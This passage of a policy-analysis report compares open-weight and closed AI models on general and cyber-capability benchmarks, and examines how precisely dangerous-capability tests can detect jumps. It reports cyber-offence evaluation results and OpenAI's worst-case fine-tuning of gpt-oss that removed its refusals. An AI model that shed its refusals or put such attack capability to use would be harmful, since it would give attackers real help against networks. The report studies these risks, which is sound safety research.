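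CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, did not obviously close the gap. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag may reflect the large jump AISI saw in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026, or just the different tests used.

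### Why the measures disagree

GLM-5.2 appears in enough of these comparisons to show how much the choice of measure matters. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds another comparison, which combines four benchmarks that test AI agents on coding, research and customer-service work.

| Measure | Closed model used for comparison | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
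| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Agent benchmarks (Cloutier and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| ECI, no allowance for ties (calculated from Epoch AI) | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |
| 32-step simulated attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The same model was three months behind on short exercises and seven months behind on long attacks. A serious intruder's work is more like the long attacks, which favours the seven-month figure, but someone who needs help with only one step of an attack may get it after four months.

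Converting points into months is also confusing. Closed models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points should take about seven months, yet Epoch AI reported a lag of four. The allowance for ties explains two months of the difference, and uneven progress explains most of the rest. The best closed score barely moved from GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0) until Gemini 3 Pro in November (153.1), then rose to 161.7 by late April 2026. At that later rate of 20 points a year, closed models gain 8 points in less than five months.

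The two figures also measure different things. Epoch AI's four months is how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model, which *How far behind are open models?* calls the backward-looking gap. Planning for misuse requires the forward-looking gap, the time until open models match today's best closed model. Nobody can observe that in advance, but if open models also gain 14 points a year, they would need about seven months to make up an 8-point gap.

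The release of Kimi K3 shows that the lag between open and closed models depends on the capability level. When Moonshot published the weights, the highest level reached by open models rose from 152.0 to 157.3, and every level in between became available at once. Closed models had passed the bottom of that range with Gemini 3 Pro, more than eight months earlier, and the top with GPT-5.4 Pro, less than five months earlier. Closed models would therefore have given eight months' warning of a dangerous skill that appears at 152.5, but less than five months' warning of one that appears at 157.

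### Closed models as an early warning

In the worked example, a four-month lag cut the time needed between the first visible danger and an unacceptable release to 5.7 months. A three-month lag would cut it to 6.7 months, and a seven-month lag to 2.7. Closed models come out often enough for this to work. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a model every 51 days on average. But safeguards on closed models limit what anyone can learn from them about actual misuse.

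The warning gets weaker if developers withhold their best models. Epoch AI's index excludes models with too few public benchmark results, so its estimates may understate the lead of closed developers. Training can also finish long before release. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4. They count 114 days from the assumed end of training for Anthropic's Mythos model to the release of Claude Fable 5. If a developer says nothing during a 114-day delay, outsiders lose almost four months of possible notice.

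However, withholding a model doesn't necessarily hide the danger. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a comparable open model had arrived. The warning period began with Anthropic's announcement, even though most people couldn't use the model. Warning depends on whether developers disclose a dangerous capability and let somebody independent, such as AISI, test for it.

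Imitation can also shorten the warning. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance and others work out how it did so and copy it, partly by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). They estimate that the catch-up time has halved in each of three eras. An updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, while Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. Another halving would cut the catch-up time to about two and a half months, not much longer than the wait between open-weight records.

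Three eras, each with its own benchmarks and hand-picked models, are weak evidence for a trend, and other measurements conflict with it. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, and Interconnects AI described it in early 2026 as steady at about six months. Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much open developers have caught up. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, though Kimi K3 may outscore it on their own tests. Even so, a plan that depends on seven months' notice would fail if the halving is real, so it would be safer to plan for less.

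An average lag gives no warning of a skill that an open model reaches first. Chinese developers have been tuning open-weight models for cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported 84.5% for GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of less than one point could be noise, but even a tie would mean little or no warning of that skill from closed models. GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%, and completed 130 tasks against 247 in a six-hour test of attack development.

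## How large is the capability step from one release to the next?

The worked example assumed that open models gain 2.3 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) every two months. That is close to the true average, but individual steps range from less than 0.2 to 6.6 points. The tables below show the rise at each release that beat the previous record, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column converts the rise to months of progress at 14 points a year, the pace of the leading models since September 2024.

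The records among all models start from OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6). Every model in this table is closed.

| Model | ECI | Days since previous record | Rise | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 142.7 | 96 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 104 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 16 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | 55 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 58 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 61 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
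| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 42 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 23 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 56 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 28 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 49 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 47 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The records among open-weight models start from DeepSeek-V3 (133.1).

| Model | ECI | Days since previous record | Rise | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
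| DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 25 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | 142.0 | 128 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 58 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 145.0 | 66 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 146.1 | 38 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 57 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 70 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 13 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 57 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
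| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | about 45 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

In both tables, a new record came every 53 days on average and added 2.2 points. But DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 together account for half of the open-weight gain, and the median open-weight step was 1.8 points. R1 came 25 days after DeepSeek-V3 and added nearly six months' worth of progress. Each score is uncertain by a few points, and only o1, R1 and Kimi K3 set records whose 90% intervals don't overlap with those of the previous record.

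If the largest plausible step is 6.6 points and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same, the gap between the first visible misuse and an unacceptable release has to be 15.6 points. With equal steps, the gap would have to be 11.3 points for releases every two months and 16 for releases every six months. Open-weight models do set new records about every two months, but the steps are so uneven that nearly all the benefit of more frequent releases is lost.

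Large steps continued after September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, against a previous record of 169 for Astra. Astra's score had risen three points in the meantime, presumably because Epoch AI had added results, so the November scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. Fable 5.2's five-point lead is about four months of progress. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

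### Did progress speed up in 2026?

AI capabilities clearly began to improve faster in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast that April, and that the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster in October. Both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

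From then until the summer of 2026, a straight line fits the records well. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the line in April 2026. No model beat Claude Fable 5 from June through August, and by the end of August the record was 2.7 points below the line. Extended to 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the line reaches about 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174 based on Epoch AI's earlier data. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. One release can't establish a faster trend, especially when rescoring may have raised its position.

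METR has published evidence of a sharper break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

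A fall in loss doesn't translate directly into a gain in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later phase in which developers reward a model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has also hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a longer output, which might explain why OpenAI's loss data break from the trend while the ECI does not.

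Individual companies have sped up more clearly than the field. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's pace on the ECI roughly doubled once, in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. METR has charted Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's internal version of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replots that chart, which has a trend of 29 points a year, and interprets it as showing a substantial jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a steeper slope.

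The size of future steps depends partly on why Anthropic's progress accelerated. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects, the acceleration may be a one-off. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, believes that AI systems have already roughly doubled the speed of research by doing more of the work. In that case steps could keep growing, although Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power may slow progress. If the pace of open models doubled to 28 points a year, releases every two months with even steps would need a gap of 20.7 points instead of 11.3.

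### The cyber results of April 2026

Capability in one field can jump while the general index rises smoothly. In April 2026, AISI tested two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI counts their results among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023.

One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Until April 2025, no model could complete any of the challenges AISI rates as expert level. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level challenges 73% of the time.

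AISI also ran the models on two simulated networks. "The Last Ones" is the 32-step corporate attack where GLM-5.2 later stalled, and "Cooling Tower" involves industrial control equipment. The best earlier model on The Last Ones was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 61 days before announcing Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 another 16 days later. AISI gave each model ten attempts per network and later repeated the tests with a newer version of Mythos Preview.

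| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview (first version tested) | Mythos Preview (newer version) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, full attacks | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, average steps | 16 | 22 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower, full attacks | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The rise from 16 steps to 22 is less abrupt than the change in full attacks, but it is still large for two months. The networks were easier targets than most real ones, because they had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

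A third measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's earlier trend, but AISI had too few long tasks to tell how far above. Its test suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt.

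Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures the leap in months, using the Cyber ECI. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Most of the fifteen or so benchmarks in the Cyber ECI test whether a model can write exploits, code that takes advantage of known flaws. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for such searches, so the increase may reflect how much searching people did. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

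Little of this showed up in the general index in April. The standard version of GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the ECI, almost exactly the previous record and 1.5 points below the trend line. Mythos Preview had no public ECI score, but on Anthropic's internal index it scored nine points above Opus 4.6, equal to nearly seven months of progress at Anthropic's earlier pace. GPT-5.5 is therefore the better example of a cyber leap that may not show up in a general score. Mythos Preview's general capability seems to have jumped as well, but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own figures to see it.

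### Why steps are uneven

Developers often build several releases on one pretrained base model before replacing it, so improvements in pretraining can accumulate for a long time before they reach users. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests this as the simplest explanation for the break in OpenAI's loss data, not as established fact. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and when it produced a new base model around March 2026, two years of research took effect together. OpenAI could then scale up quickly with computing power it already had.

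More reinforcement learning can produce a large capability step without a new base model. DeepSeek made R1 by training the base model of DeepSeek-V3 to reason, and this was the largest open-weight step in the table. Pretraining loss would not have shown it, because the base model was the same.

Developers can also concentrate on one kind of task. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the ECI but 164 on a software version, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7 Code eight weeks after K2.6, and it scored half a point lower than K2.6 on the general index, so the index would not have shown even a big improvement in programming. Dangerous skills may also improve without deliberate effort. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better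 programming and greater autonomy.

Finally, a model can do more when its user spends more on running it. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each attack on a simulated network, 40 times the limit it used to measure task length. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets. Some of the apparent step between models therefore comes from higher spending. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 used almost four times the median number of output tokens to top another general index, at an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. With open weights, the attacker sets the budget, so a developer who tests a model on a small budget before publishing it may underestimate how much capability the release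 will add.

### Version numbers

Companies choose version numbers themselves, and a small change in the number can accompany a large change in capability. Z.ai's score rose by 4.7 points in the 55 days from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1, but by only 1.2 from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2. Anthropic's score rose by 5.0 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, more than the 3.9 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Fasano and colleagues judged GLM-5.3, another change of 0.1, comparable to Mythos Preview in cyber capability.

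A model can become more capable without getting a new version number. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 with a score of 149.2, and an August update scored 155.2, which is five months' progress in less than four months. Mythos Preview also had two versions under the same name. Epoch AI found that the early one was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks and the later one was much better. This confused the public debate because people were comparing results from different versions. A rule that requires new tests only for a new model number would miss changes like these.

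The early version of Mythos Preview also suggests that some leaps come from the timing of releases. Capability may have risen fairly smoothly during training, while outsiders saw only the versions Anthropic shared. If so, more frequent releases would have divided the leap into smaller steps, though they couldn't have divided a jump that happened within a few weeks of training.

### Steady growth or leaps?

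Simple trends have held well, which supports people who expect steady growth. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's software tasks, which cover a broader but related skill. Adding Mythos Preview shortened it only to 4.0 months.

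Evaluators have relied on such trends to judge new releases. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to produce a model that was dangerous because it could automate AI research or escape human control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated that it could complete tasks of roughly 162 minutes half the time, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR found this in line with the trend and judged the model a low-risk increment. It also checked that OpenAI had made no risky change to the model's architecture or training incentives. METR's argument therefore applies only while developers keep using a similar method, and the largest steps tend to come when they change it.

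Those who expect leaps can point to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and to how quickly the trend had changed before then. In November 2025, AISI estimated that task length doubled every eight months, which means it grows 2.8 times in a year. At the later estimate of 4.7 months, it grows 5.9 times. A government that had planned around the November estimate would have been too slow even without the two April models. AISI does not know whether those models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

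The data support extrapolating the direction and rough pace of cyber capability, with an allowance of several months for a leap. If an open-weight model came out seven months ahead of trend, as Mythos Preview did, the time needed between first visible misuse and an unacceptable release would rise from 9.7 months to 16.7 in the two-monthly example, and to 22.7 at the upper end of Epoch AI's interval. Open models may not repeat the closed models' leaps in one step, and AISI says its results can't predict whether they will. But Kimi K3's rise of 5.3 points shows that open-weight developers can also make large steps.

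For biology, the evidence doesn't support either view. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. It gets cyber scores from before and after a release by rerunning the same simulated attack on each new model. For biological weapons, developers often have to rely on substitute tests such as multiple-choice questions. Scores on those might rise steadily while the practical help a model gives stays flat, or level off just as that help becomes dangerous. Anthropic's finding that it couldn't rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping state weapons programmes is a reason for caution, but it provides no score to compare with the next model's.

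## How small a change in dangerous capability can tests detect?

The worked example assumed that tests can detect a difference of two ECI points, or about 1.7 months of progress. Tests of dangerous capability are much smaller than the general index, which makes them less sensitive to small differences, and most are less sensitive for other reasons too.

### Too few tasks

AISI relied mainly on 70 short tasks to estimate how far open models trail closed ones in cyber capability. It rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person without security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each expert task therefore counts for 12.5 percentage points of the expert-level score.

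If a model can solve a share p of all tasks of a certain kind, its score on a sample of n such tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 6 percentage points for 70 tasks and 18 points for 8. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.4 times larger, and a difference has to be about twice its standard error before testers can be 95% confident that it isn't chance. Two models would therefore have to differ by 17 points on 70 tasks, or by 49 points on 8. If one model solved three of the eight expert tasks and its successor solved six, the improvement could still be chance.

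AISI's tests are somewhat more precise than these figures suggest. AISI gives every model the same tasks, so an unusually easy task helps them all, and part of the error cancels out when the models are compared. It also allows five attempts per task, which reduces the effect of luck, though eight tasks still have to represent all of expert hacking. Adding tasks improves precision only slowly. By the same calculation, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 770 tasks.

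Simulated attacks on whole networks provide even fewer observations. A model that fails all ten of AISI's attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 completed no full attacks and the first version of Claude Mythos Preview completed three, but this is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed six, which is stronger evidence. If it were only as good as Opus 4.6, all six successes would have gone to it about one time in 185.

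### Pass-or-fail scoring

Testers can get more information from the same ten attempts by counting the steps a model completes. Suppose that each step of a 32-step attack succeeds with the same probability p, and that the attack ends at the first failure. The model then completes the whole attack with probability p³², and the average number of steps it completes is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p^{32})}{1-p}$$

| Success rate per step | Full attacks | Average steps completed | Chance of at least one full attack in ten attempts |
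|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 8.7 | 29% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 15.3 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 52% | 23.3 | over 99% |

When the success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the average number of steps completed more than doubles, but ten attempts will probably still produce no full attack. A further rise to 0.98 increases the share of attempts that complete the full attack from 3% to 52%. Someone who counts only full attacks will therefore see almost no change for a long time, followed by a sudden jump.

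AISI's results followed this pattern. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. None of the seven finished the attack, so a pass-or-fail score would have stayed at zero for 18 months. Mythos Preview then finished it in April 2026.

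Real steps are not equally hard, though. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. From these averages, the formula predicts that Opus 4.6 would complete the full attack in about two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in four or five. Both models completed fewer, probably because a few steps are much harder than the rest. Counting steps can also exaggerate how close a model is to finishing. The best run in the seven-model comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours needed for the whole attack. Weighting each step by expert time would give a fairer score.

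Scores rose even more abruptly on a harder test. After April, AISI built new simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, while the two newer models solved it in every completed run. The full-attack score therefore went from 0% to 100% with no intermediate result as a warning.

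### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about scoring and sudden jumps a few years earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and noted that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

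Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of score had produced most of the jumps. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases came from two scores, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit in arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. By adding many more questions, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got some of them exactly right.

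This explained many of the jumps but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when scoring gave partial credit. Better scoring can therefore give earlier warning of many abilities, but developers can't count on it for all of them. Even when scores rise smoothly, harm may rise suddenly, because an attacker usually needs the whole attack to work.

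### Budgets and tools

A test can also underestimate a model if the testers let it use too few tokens. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured hacking ability by task length, as AISI does, but at a 50% success rate rather than 80%. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that ten professional security experts took part in the study. The length of tasks that models could complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. With a limit of two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could do tasks that take experts about three hours.

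Lyptus then took the tasks that GPT-5.3-Codex had failed and reran them with ten million tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, this raised the task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase would take ten months of progress.

The 10.5-hour figure is uncertain for two reasons. Rerunning only the failures gives the model a second try as well as a bigger budget, and a model that solves a task half the time would solve it 75% of the time with two tries. The figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task the summary lists takes 6.8 hours. Even so, real attackers can also retry, and many can pay for ten million tokens.

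AISI found a similar effect on its simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no technical skill from the person running the model. On its short tasks, AISI caps usage at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. The cap lowers scores, and because recent models gain more from larger budgets, it probably also hides part of the trend.

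Tests with a low token budget can be more reliable for comparing models than for judging whether a model is dangerous. When AISI repeated its comparison of open and closed models with 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones. But a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to publish needs to know what it can do with an attacker's budget.

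Test results also depend on the tools a model has. RAND, a policy research organisation, found that novices struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people without security expertise can now solve all of those challenges with an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can run commands itself. Better models account for some of the change, but a study of chatbots could not have measured what the same models would do as agents.

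Different test set-ups can give similar trends but very different levels. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 study that found a doubling time of about five months, close to Lyptus's figure. But the best models in that study managed only six-minute tasks, partly because they got a single attempt at each. At that rate, they would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Lyptus's method gives three hours. Progress may have been faster than Peters's trend, but the two studies also used different benchmarks. A danger threshold based on one study's scale could be badly wrong if applied to the other's.

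### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what an attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but can't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI fine-tuned a nearly finished version of gpt-oss with its own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The resulting models also no longer refused harmful requests.

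In biology, Wallace and colleagues let the model browse the web and tested it on laboratory troubleshooting, mistakes in protocols, unwritten practical knowledge and attack planning. In cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on professional-level challenges held out from training and on five small simulated networks.

On one biology test, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat human experts. A developer testing only the release version would have learned nothing about its biological capability from that score. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. Having several copies vote on an answer didn't improve results, so extra elicitation doesn't always help.

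OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level, did better than fine-tuned gpt-oss in cybersecurity and on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On that test, gpt-oss led by one point. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of an open model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open models, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

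Fine-tuning gpt-oss to estimate the worst case gives much stronger evidence than an ordinary pre-release test, but Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Their result is a worst case only for the methods of August 2025, and attackers can apply newer methods to the same weights. Few open-weight developers have OpenAI's training methods or a stronger closed model for comparison.

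### Tests that models have outgrown

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it. Understanding AI, a newsletter, cites MMLU, a set of exam questions that models mastered. Researchers replaced it with a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam. When that exam was released in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

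In Epoch AI's formula for benchmark scores, an improvement in capability changes the score most when the score is around 50%. At 95%, the same improvement raises it only about a fifth as much. Sampling noise also shrinks near the ceiling, but not enough to make up for this. The smallest detectable difference in capability is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

so a test is 2.3 times as coarse at 95% as at 50%, and five times as coarse at 99%. The same is true at scores of 5% and 1%, so a test that is far too hard gives as little warning as one that is far too easy.

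AISI's short cyber tasks have nearly reached this point. The longest would take an expert only 12 hours, and without the cap on tokens, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a maximum task length. Mythos Preview got a perfect score on the six longest tasks, but with so few tasks, it could still fail almost two in five of that kind.

METR had the same trouble with software tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans about five hours half the time, and that for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, the figure was about 12 hours. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite was nearly saturated. It had few very long tasks, and for many of those, the human times were guessed rather than measured.

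The critical post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives an older example. METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet was released 15 months later and was obviously more capable. Such overlap makes it hard to judge a single release from the published chart, though the underlying data may still separate the two models, especially if both attempted the same tasks.

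The trend over several years is more reliable than any one score. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but systematic errors in the human times could make each model's task length too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Such an error shifts all the models together, so it has little effect on comparisons between releases but matters a great deal for a rule that stops releases at a fixed task length, such as 40 hours.

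A tenfold increase in task length also doesn't always reflect the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's task length can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it would need to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold jump in the lower range could cause unnecessary alarm.

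*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure. METR updated its tests in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but did worse on those that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

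The new tasks give models room to improve again, but open-ended work is harder to score. METR's staff had to judge the proposed evaluations themselves, whereas a computer can check whether a program works. Models that produce zero useful designs may also be getting closer without anyone seeing it, as may models that complete zero full attacks.

Saturation is a particular problem for a policy of releasing models until they look dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releases partly by arguing that the risk is below some upper limit. A low score on a hard, well-elicited test supports that argument, but a near-perfect score doesn't, because it shows only the minimum the model can do.

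Official danger levels can be even coarser than the tests behind them. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI rated o3 below that level in April 2025 and treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July. A model can improve a lot without leaving the lower category, so if a developer publishes only the category, outsiders may get no warning before it changes.

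### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems because it changes gradually and has no pass mark. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies use it, along with other measurements, to set shared limits on development. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

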